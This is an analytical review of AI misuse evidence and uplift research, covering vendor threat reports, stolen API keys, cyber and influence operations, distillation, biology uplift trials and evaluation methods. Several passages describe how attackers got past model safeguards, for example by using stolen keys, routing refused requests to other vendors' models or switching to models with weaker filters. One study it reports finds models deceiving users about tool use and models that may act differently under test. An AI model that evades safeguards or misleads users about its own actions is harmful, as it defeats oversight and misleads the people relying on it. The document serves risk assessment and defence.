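Many of these attackers used models at someone else's expense. Programs connect to a commercial model with an access key, a string of characters that identifies the paying customer. The hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen keys. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic reports no breach of its own systems in these cases.

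Estimates of what a poor attacker can do with a closed model often assume that the attacker's budget limits the number of attempts. With a stolen API key, that number depends instead on how long the owner takes to notice. Stolen keys also make account bans slower and less certain, because the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer.

The extortionist tried more than a dozen ways to steal access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed.

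#### Biological research

Anthropic also describes five biological cases in which people got around its regional restrictions to do work that could help either medicine or a weapons programme. It does not claim that any of the scientists involved meant harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries, so none of the five is an established case of misuse.

In one case, researchers asked for help with a grant application for work that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's filters blocked every exchange. The platform that served these researchers lost its accounts but returned within days, and it began using other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude later gave editorial help with some of the project's papers.

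In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages about bird flu with Claude over several weeks. Filters on the stronger models limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among the weakest models available. Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical.

Anthropic's filters blocked little of the work in the remaining three cases. In one, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. Two other researchers used Claude in projects on toxins. The filters let nearly all of that work through by design, because Anthropic had built them to stop novices from making known weapons.

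These are records of planning, analysis and paperwork. They show what scientists wanted from the model, but not whether it improved any laboratory work, which takes a controlled trial to measure. They are also a small part of what Anthropic saw. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic counted roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

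#### The absence of the strongest models

Only one case, a case of distillation, involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models. The others used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models.

This could mean that safeguards and restricted access worked. The evidence is fairly weak, because Mythos Preview went only to approved organisations and Mythos 5 came out in June, less than three months before the period ended. The record would also look the same if misuse had occurred and Anthropic had failed to detect it.

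The distillation case is more informative because it shows an abandoned attempt. Before releasing its open-weight model GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to extract cyber skills from leading American models. Anthropic reports that Fable's safeguards hampered the attempt until Z.ai abandoned it. Z.ai's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

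Unauthorised distillation can pass dangerous abilities to a model without passing on the safeguards, although it is not itself an attack on anyone's network. GLM-5.3 later wrote the Firefox exploits, but nobody has shown how much of that skill came from other models' answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, which began by early July 2026, to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's own models.

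### Missed abilities and failed safeguards

These cases are hard to match to release documents because Anthropic names only the model family for most of its cyber cases. A rough verdict is still possible for most of them.

The 2025 espionage campaign is the clearest case. Shortly before disclosing it, Anthropic had argued that models had become useful for cyber operations, citing evaluations in which cyber abilities had doubled in six months. Its tests were therefore detecting the ability around the time of the attacks, but the safeguards failed.

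No model completed AISI's range The Last Ones until April 2026. In the first months covered by Anthropic's September report, attackers were therefore breaking into real organisations with models that could not finish the range, which can at first look like a failure of testing.

But the range requires a model to take over a whole network alone. A real attacker can choose a weak victim, start with a stolen password, settle for the data within reach, and step in when the model gets stuck. The tests correctly measured what the models did by themselves, but failure on the range did not show that the models were of little use to intruders.

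The Chinese-speaking group's search for unknown flaws is the best candidate for an ability that evaluations missed. One part of the operation yielded more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. Anthropic had presented finding such flaws as the great advance of Mythos Preview, a stronger model than any the group used, and Opus 4.6 had failed Semgrep's whole-file test. The group's models worked around the clock with good tools and could test each exploit on a copy of the product. Semgrep's test was not a release evaluation and did little to draw out the model's full ability, so the comparison only suggests a gap. Settling the question would require knowing which model version the group used and what score Anthropic gave that version at release.

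Anthropic had concluded from its biology evaluations that the 2025 models Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The bird flu case is consistent with that conclusion, though Anthropic assessed both the models and the case. Anthropic says it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models.

| Case | What tests had suggested | Verdict |
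|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Fast-growing cyber ability | Ability showed up in tests; safeguards failed |
| Espionage, extortion and hacktivism, 2026 | Useful skills, but no complete takeover of a test network before April | Known ability; safeguards failed, sometimes because stolen keys hid the user |
| Search for unknown flaws | Strongest in Mythos Preview | Possibly a missed ability |
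| Virus grant application | Enough concern to justify filters | Safeguards held; users turned to other models |
| Bird flu research | Little help to experts from 2025 models | Consistent with the tests |
| Grant drafted by Opus 5 | No firm assurance either way | Uncertain ability; filters let the request through |
| Toxin research | Unclear without the model versions | Filters let the work through by design |

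Some misuse needs no dangerous ability. Anthropic found a company that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A capability evaluation would not flag the ability to hold a friendly conversation, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

Weak or narrow safeguards therefore explain more of these cases than abilities missed in testing do. However, the cases are skewed toward this result because they come from Anthropic, which has tested its own models at length and sees only what people do with them on its service. Its records do not cover the conditions most likely to produce a large elicitation gap, such as private retraining of an open-weight model.

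### What other companies have found

Google, Microsoft and outside researchers provide some of the missing evidence because they also investigate attacks from the victim's side. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first exploit for a previously unknown flaw that Google believes a criminal group developed with AI. Google found the exploit before the group could use it in a planned mass attack, and may have prevented that attack. The investigators inferred the use of AI from the style of the code. They did not think the model was Google's Gemini, but they did not identify it, so nobody can tell which developer's tests, if any, missed this ability.

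Evidence on open-weight models is more scattered. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to 'Enhance All Stages' of Malicious Attacks* summarises a November 2025 Google report on at least five families of malware that use AI models while they run. One of the models was Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the same family as the one Wei and colleagues taught to improve its own hacking. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google reported in September 2026 that attackers were using both commercial and open-weight models to research flaws, draft exploits and write malware. Google had not yet seen AI carry out the whole process without people, from finding an unknown flaw to exploiting it on a real target.

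An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly concludes that open-weight models speed up expert hackers' work but cannot run a whole campaign on request. The article also covers a case from OALABS Research, whose analysts obtained a single hacker's working files from a computer he had compromised. He had used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, automating part of the work. Files like these can show how an attacker combined models from two companies, neither of which could see all of his activity.

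The reports from late 2026 describe more automation. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports Google's account of a system the attackers used in November or earlier. Google also found that such tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. A model that scores well on a cyber range without defenders by being fast but easy to detect may therefore do worse against a company that is watching for attacks.

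*AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that state groups and criminals are both adopting frameworks in which several agents share the work. In December, Microsoft linked one ready-made framework, CyberStrikeAI, to a break-in at an internet provider. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the intruder reached subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes. Such speed is a form of uplift that a pass rate doesn't measure. Two models may both complete a cyber range, but the faster one gives defenders less time to react.

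#### Influence operations

Tests can also suggest more misuse than occurs, and the clearest examples are in propaganda. Models write persuasive text easily, but propagandists also need people to read it. One commercial network in Anthropic's September report published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement. The operations that reached the widest real audiences distributed their material through state radio or television.

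OpenAI's cases are similar. In August 2026 it banned accounts behind a fake think tank. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the operation as elaborate but apparently limited to relatively small audiences.

A Russian campaign in Latin America in October reached further. OpenAI rated it Category 5 on a six-level scale of reach, the highest rating it had given to any operation it disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operators had mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create the campaign's content. The seriousness of an operation is therefore not always due to the model it used.

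### What developers cannot see

A published case has to pass through several filters. The attacker must use that developer's service, the developer must notice, and it must decide to publish. If these steps were independent, the share of all misuse that appears in one developer's report would be

*share on its service × share it detects × share it publishes*

If, for illustration, the three shares were 30%, 40% and 10%, the developer would publish about 1% of all cases. Nobody knows the real shares, and they change as detection improves and attackers move elsewhere. Counts of published cases therefore cannot show how common misuse is, and they cannot reliably show whether it is growing.

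Attackers often work across several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that banned users increasingly seemed to rely on more than one model, and its February 2026 report of the same title repeated the point. The platform that sent refused biology requests elsewhere is an extreme case. Anthropic could see the requests it blocked but not the other companies' answers, so its record for that project may look reassuring even if the researchers got what they needed from another company.

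Some activity on a developer's own service is also hidden from it. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will keep no record of their conversations, and the biology platform used such an arrangement. Resellers mix many unrelated people's traffic in a single account. In influence operations, Anthropic can't see what happens to the material after it leaves its service, so it relies on outside research to find out.

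The largest gap in the records is for models that people run on their own computers, because the developers see none of the requests. Investigators learn of misuse of these models only when it leaves evidence elsewhere, such as in malware or on a seized server. The small number of documented cases involving open-weight models is therefore consistent with either little misuse or a lot. Commercial models account for most published cases at least partly because their owners keep records.

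### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

Threat reports describe misuse after it has happened. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) tests whether a developer can predict how a model will behave once it is in use. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the team graded real conversations with the new model in the same way and compared the rates.

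The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The team settled its main predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, although it had improved the method after the model's release.

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 comparisons where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 of the 13 right. Across 60 pairs of category and release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

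That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and a forecast that repeated the old rates could also correlate strongly with the new ones. For GPT-5.4, the team compared its method with that forecast. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed a lot.

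The simulation's worst error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real services, which engineers could probably reduce.

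The method also helps evaluators who worry that models behave differently when tested. When the team asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classified about 5% of both the real and the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 99 to 100% of ordinary evaluation runs.

#### Why these are not rates of misuse

The study counts bad replies regardless of who asked for them or why. Its rate therefore includes cases where a model deceives an innocent user, even though nobody has misused the model. The rate could also miss the dating-app company's misuse, because each of the company's messages would look like ordinary role-play.

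The sample also excludes three likely sources of serious misuse: business customers, programs that connect to the model directly, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, 80% had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team simulated Codex separately, but only with traffic from OpenAI employees.

An attacker's behaviour is hard to capture with simulations based on old conversations, even with the right sample. Most of the simulation covers a single reply, while an attacker who is refused can rephrase the request or try another account. The old conversations also come from people who chose to use the old model. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not, the people who want that ability may not have started asking for it yet.

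Then there is rarity. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a simulation of 1 million conversations contains even one is

*1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 10%*

One suggestion is to sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the oversampling afterwards. Developers could go further by replaying conversations they already hold from banned accounts with a new model before release. This would show how much more help the same attackers would have received, with safeguards on and off, but not how many new attackers a stronger model would attract.

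## Trials and analyses of whether capability becomes harm

Even an accurate capability test can give the wrong picture of later misuse, because harm also depends on people. Someone has to want to cause it, choose the model for the job, succeed more often than they would have without it, and do real damage. For a single kind of attack, the harm that a model adds in a year is roughly

*added harm = N × a × (p₁ − p₀) × D*

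Here N is the number of attempts, a is the share of attempts that use the model, p₁ and p₀ are the chances of success with and without it, and D is the average damage from a success. A capability evaluation provides evidence mainly about p₁. A model can also raise N by attracting people who would not otherwise have tried.

Two invented cases show how much a test score and added harm can diverge. In the first, 1,000 gangs each attempt one email fraud, which requires writing a convincing message, reaching a victim and collecting the money. Without a model, a gang writes a convincing message 95% of the time and completes the other steps 5% of the time, so its chance of success is p₀ = 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A new model then raises the best score on a test of convincing writing from 40% to 99%. Nobody used the old model, because the gangs wrote better themselves. If every gang uses the new one,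 the chance of success becomes p₁ = 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. The score rises by 59 points, while the expected number of successful frauds rises by two, from 47.5 to 49.5.

In the other case, 100 criminal groups each attempt one network break-in, which has 20 steps that must all succeed. Without a model they succeed 5% of the time. A model's score on single steps rises from 90% to 95%. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all 20 rises from 0.90²⁰ ≈ 0.12 to 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. Suppose 10% of the groups bother with the weaker model and 50% use the stronger one:

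*weaker model: 100 × 0.10 × (0.12 − 0.05) = 0.7 extra break-ins*

*stronger model: 100 × 0.50 × (0.36 − 0.05) = 15.5 extra break-ins*

A five-point rise in the score increased the added harm more than 20-fold, partly because better performance also changed the number of groups that used the model.

### The critique of cyber evaluations

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to hacking. Risk assessors normally identify a hazard and estimate its frequency and consequences. A benchmark identifies the hazard and helps estimate its frequency. Frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the AI tool, which they are more likely to do if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more victims at once, requires little skill or helps them evade defences. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds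 of attack possible, and how many new attackers it brings in.

Their main example is phishing, in which fraudsters send deceptive messages to steal money or passwords. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and researchers had shown that models write effective phishing emails. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. If losing free domains cut attacks so sharply, writing the emails was probably not what limited the fraudsters. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their messages suspicious on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply, in which case a test of fluent writing would measure the wrong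 skill.

The phishing counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Better messages could raise the share of recipients who fall for them, or the amount each victim loses, without changing the number of reported attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption would also fit the figures.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 100 neutrally worded questions that a hacker might ask an assistant. The models complied with 90 to 99% of them and answered 33 to 55% correctly. The same models complied only 8 to 34% of the time on an existing set of openly malicious requests, so tests with crude prompts had made refusals look more effective than they were. The two researchers still rated the risk as moderate. Such an assistant speeds up known techniques, but its user still needs technical knowledge and can't attack many more victims at once.

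That rating is a judgement, since the study doesn't quantify adoption or damage. It also depended on attackers needing great skill to build a working hacking agent, which was true in early 2025 but no longer is. The study warned that adoption could grow if this changed, and Anthropic's records of misuse show that adoption has since grown.

Critics could object that nobody can predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so researchers should test widely and treat the results as early warnings. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their list of factors is incomplete, but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. This argument is stronger for choosing research projects than for deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because a developer who misjudges what attackers will adopt cannot take the weights back.

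### Two trials with novices

Controlled trials can estimate the difference between p₁ and p₀, and there was a clear reason to run them in biology. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties by early 2025, but it was unclear whether novices could use such knowledge in a laboratory. Two trials published in February 2026 gave novices access to models from around mid-2025.

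In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. The trial was only partly randomised. Ten participants answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47, who could program, usually did one long task each, either with models or without them.

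Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help novices do biology tasks in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and models whose safety filters were switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together represent the skills needed to produce a virus. The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks.

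| | Computer-based trial | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Measure | Accuracy on biology tasks | Completion of three core tasks |
| Internet only | about 5% | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Internet and models | over 17% | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Effect | Odds ratio 4.16 | Risk ratio 0.79 |
| 95% range | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

Access to models raised novices' accuracy about 3.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares the odds of a right answer, p / (1 − p). Novices with models beat experts on three of the four question sets that both groups answered, including the Virology Capabilities Test, where they scored 27.7% against the experts' 22.2%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the trial was designed to give novices ample time.

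In the laboratory, the group with models did slightly better on most secondary measures. More of its members succeeded at four of the five tasks, and they generally got further through the steps of each task. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with models, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

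### Written tests as proxies for laboratory work

The computer-based trial's central estimate is a 3.4-fold rise from 5% accuracy, while the laboratory trial's is 1.4-fold, and there are good reasons to expect a gap. The benefit could still be the same size in both trials, because the low end of the computer-based trial's range is a 2.4-fold rise, just inside the laboratory trial's upper limit of 2.6.

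A written test requires only the right answer, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to notice what is going wrong, which people may learn better by watching than by reading. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes on a task that required exact sequence analysis. Novices with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but requested the right materials at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a bad answer.

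A written test may therefore show fairly well whether a model helps people get started but be a poor guide to whether they finish.

One result in the computer-based trial suggests that some of the uplift on written tasks comes from finding information faster. When the organisers gave all participants the key scientific paper for a virology design task, the group with models did no better than the group without, scoring 53% against 58%. This is weak evidence, because the organisers had accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

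Written plans are closer to a real attack than quiz answers are. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study for Amazon in which 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either an unreleased model or ordinary internet search. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. They rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones, yet only the radiological plans met the study's criteria for uplift. Amazon then added safeguards, retested the model and found that it no longer crossed the thresholds.

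So a model can give expert-level instruction without clearly improving what people produce, and a release decision based only on the quality of its answers would have overstated the danger in three of the four subjects. But to count as confirmed uplift, a grade had to rise by at least a tenth of its scale, and the rise had to be statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. The chemical plans improved on some practical measures, but only in revision. The lack of confirmed uplift therefore doesn't show that there was none. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades for likely success are expert guesses.

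### What the laboratory result leaves open

The laboratory trial was too small given how few participants completed the tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had also asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong prediction record), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome. The forecasts reported in the trial paper were 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than the researchers or forecasters expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

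Models have also improved a great deal since August 2025. On the same virology test where novices with models scored 27.7%, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on its own. For the reasons above, that increase in written knowledge may not carry over to the laboratory, but the old trial doesn't rule that out.

The participants probably got less from the models than a practised user would. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work to one. Using the models more did not predict success at cell culture, which suggests that the obstacle was participants' skill in using them or the models' limits. In the computer-based trial, models working alone often outscored the novices who had access to them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. An attacker who knew when to trust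 the model would do better than those novices did.

Trained people can catch errors that a novice would follow, and they already have the manual skills that the novices lacked. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents let experts test and refine far more designs than before. A trial with novices provides no evidence about this claim, and experts are harder to study because their experience varies so much that two small groups of them are unlikely to be evenly matched.

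A real attacker would also have to obtain the laboratory and materials that the trial supplied. Both p₁ and p₀ would therefore be lower outside the trial, so even a large ratio between them could mean few additional successes. But if one success could start an epidemic, D is so large that a 1.4-fold increase in a very small probability may still be too much.

### Making uplift the central measure

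Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose that developers treat uplift as a core safety metric. They define it as a ratio:

*U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it*

They want every study to include a third condition in which the model works alone. This separates cases where people and the model achieve something together from cases where a person simply passes on the model's answer. The computer-based trial included this comparison, which showed how much of the model's ability the novices left unused.

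A ratio is easy to compare across studies, but it doesn't show the increase in successes per attempt, which is what matters for harm. U is 5 whether a model raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 or from 10% to 50%, but the second increase is 1,000 times as large. Developers would need to publish the success rates with and without the model, which is also part of the proposal.

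The ratio also becomes infinite when nobody succeeds without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a wholly new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny, but in a small study it could easily occur by chance. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, a control group of eight has a 66% chance of including none of them (0.95⁸), and at least one of Anthropic's past trials had groups of that size. Small samples may also explain why Anthropic reported a ratio of 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on drafting weapons-acquisition plans in one system card and 1.5 in the next.

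The proposal's statistical advice deals with part of this problem. Missing a real danger is worse here than raising a false alarm, unlike in most behavioural research. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the smallest effect that would be a safety concern and recruiting enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it. They also warn that strict corrections for multiple comparisons, such as the one in Amazon's study, can hide real risks. A study that finds no effect should have to show that any effect is below a limit set in advance.

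The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the increase it must detect. At the laboratory trial's base rate of 6.6%, a standard approximation for a one-sided test at the 5% level gives about 440 people per group to detect a doubling and about 45 to detect a fivefold rise. The trial was large enough to detect a fivefold rise, the example Vaccaro and colleagues use, and its results exclude one. But it provides little evidence about whether there was a doubling.

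*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes the development of a laboratory protocol, rejects this emphasis on statistical power. It argues that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from an uplift study, so researchers should describe in detail how a model changes what people do. Such descriptions helped explain the null result in the later trial. But Amazon used its study to decide which safeguards to add before release, and a developer making that kind of decision needs to know whether the effect is large.

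### Specifying which attacker a test stands for

The term "novice" covers different people in these studies. The laboratory trial admitted biology students with almost no practical experience, while the computer-based trial included people with degrees in English and philosophy, and some who had tested models before. Company policies are even vaguer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who wrote the computer-based trial) surveyed twelve developers' safety policies and found undefined phrases such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced", and several policies that did not describe an attacker at all. Major developers of open-weight models had mostly published no descriptions of attackers.

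Zhang proposes that developers describe each attacker by six attributes, with 29 levels in total:

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Prompts an existing product | Advances the field |
| Knowledge of the subject | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | Institution of 100 or more |
| Facilities | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent sites |
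| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months |

One worked profile is a lone extremist with graduate training in microbiology, access to a university laboratory and several months to work, but little money or skill with AI. This person already has the knowledge a quiz for novices would test, so Zhang concludes that testers should instead recruit trained biologists and see whether the model helps them plan. The other profile is a group of five criminals who are fairly good with AI and have some money, but know little about their target and want results within a week. For them, the test should measure how much the model speeds up research on a target over several sessions.

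Under this scheme, the participants in the laboratory trial combined little knowledge and basic AI skills with a professional laboratory and two months to use it. Few real attackers have that combination, and the trial provides no direct evidence about the lone microbiologist.

The scheme allows 12,500 different profiles (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 4), so developers could test only a handful. They could save effort with Clymer's approach, in which a strong stand-in represents every weaker attacker. This works for measuring performance but not uplift, because an expert may gain less from a model than a novice. The levels can also mislead, because someone at the lowest level of AI skill who downloads a ready-made hacking framework can do things that the scheme assigns only to higher levels.

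Zhang wants developers to set these profiles before testing, independent auditors to check that the tests match them, and a public registry to record both. This would make it harder for developers to decide, after a reassuring result, which attacker the test had represented. It would also add work before each release. Zhang considers the process most urgent for developers of open-weight models, who have so far shown the least interest.

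### Time, ethics and ageing results

Good trials are expensive. The laboratory trial scheduled 39 four-hour sessions for each of 153 people, or about 24,000 hours of paid work. A version with 440 people per group would need about 137,000 hours. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. The median study had 110 participants in total. Three of the 16 studies they discussed were unlikely ever to be published, for security or commercial reasons, so other researchers will probably not be able to learn from them.

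The interviewees also described problems that medical trials rarely face. A drug stays the same during a trial, but companies keep updating their models, so the treatment being tested can change. In the laboratory trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 partway through and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Finding a control group that doesn't use AI is also getting harder. Four of the 76 people who were supposed to rely on the internet alone admitted to occasionally using AI tools for study, although excluding them did not change the conclusions. If ordinary search includes AI answers, researchers also have to decide whether p₀ should include them.

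Uplift studies also have to use proxy tasks, because testing the real ones would be unethical, and researchers need some reason to believe that the proxies predict uplift on the real tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest rating tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. They would accept a proxy that explains a little over 25% of the variation. Experts would still have to judge how well results from the most dangerous permissible task apply to the forbidden one.

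Results also age faster than researchers can publish them. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its paper came out six months later. By December 2026, even the newest models its participants had used were about 16 months old. To keep up, Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating the uplift of each new model from its benchmark scores:

*U ≈ β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + …*

Researchers would calculate the weights β from past trials and run a new trial only as an occasional check, or when the forecast crosses a threshold. This would be quick and cheap, but it assumes a stable link between benchmarks and uplift. The forecasters who expected models to double laboratory completion rates had made a similar assumption. There is also very little data to fit. Of the nine earlier studies in the proposal's review, only five reported enough to calculate a ratio, and all five were about biology.
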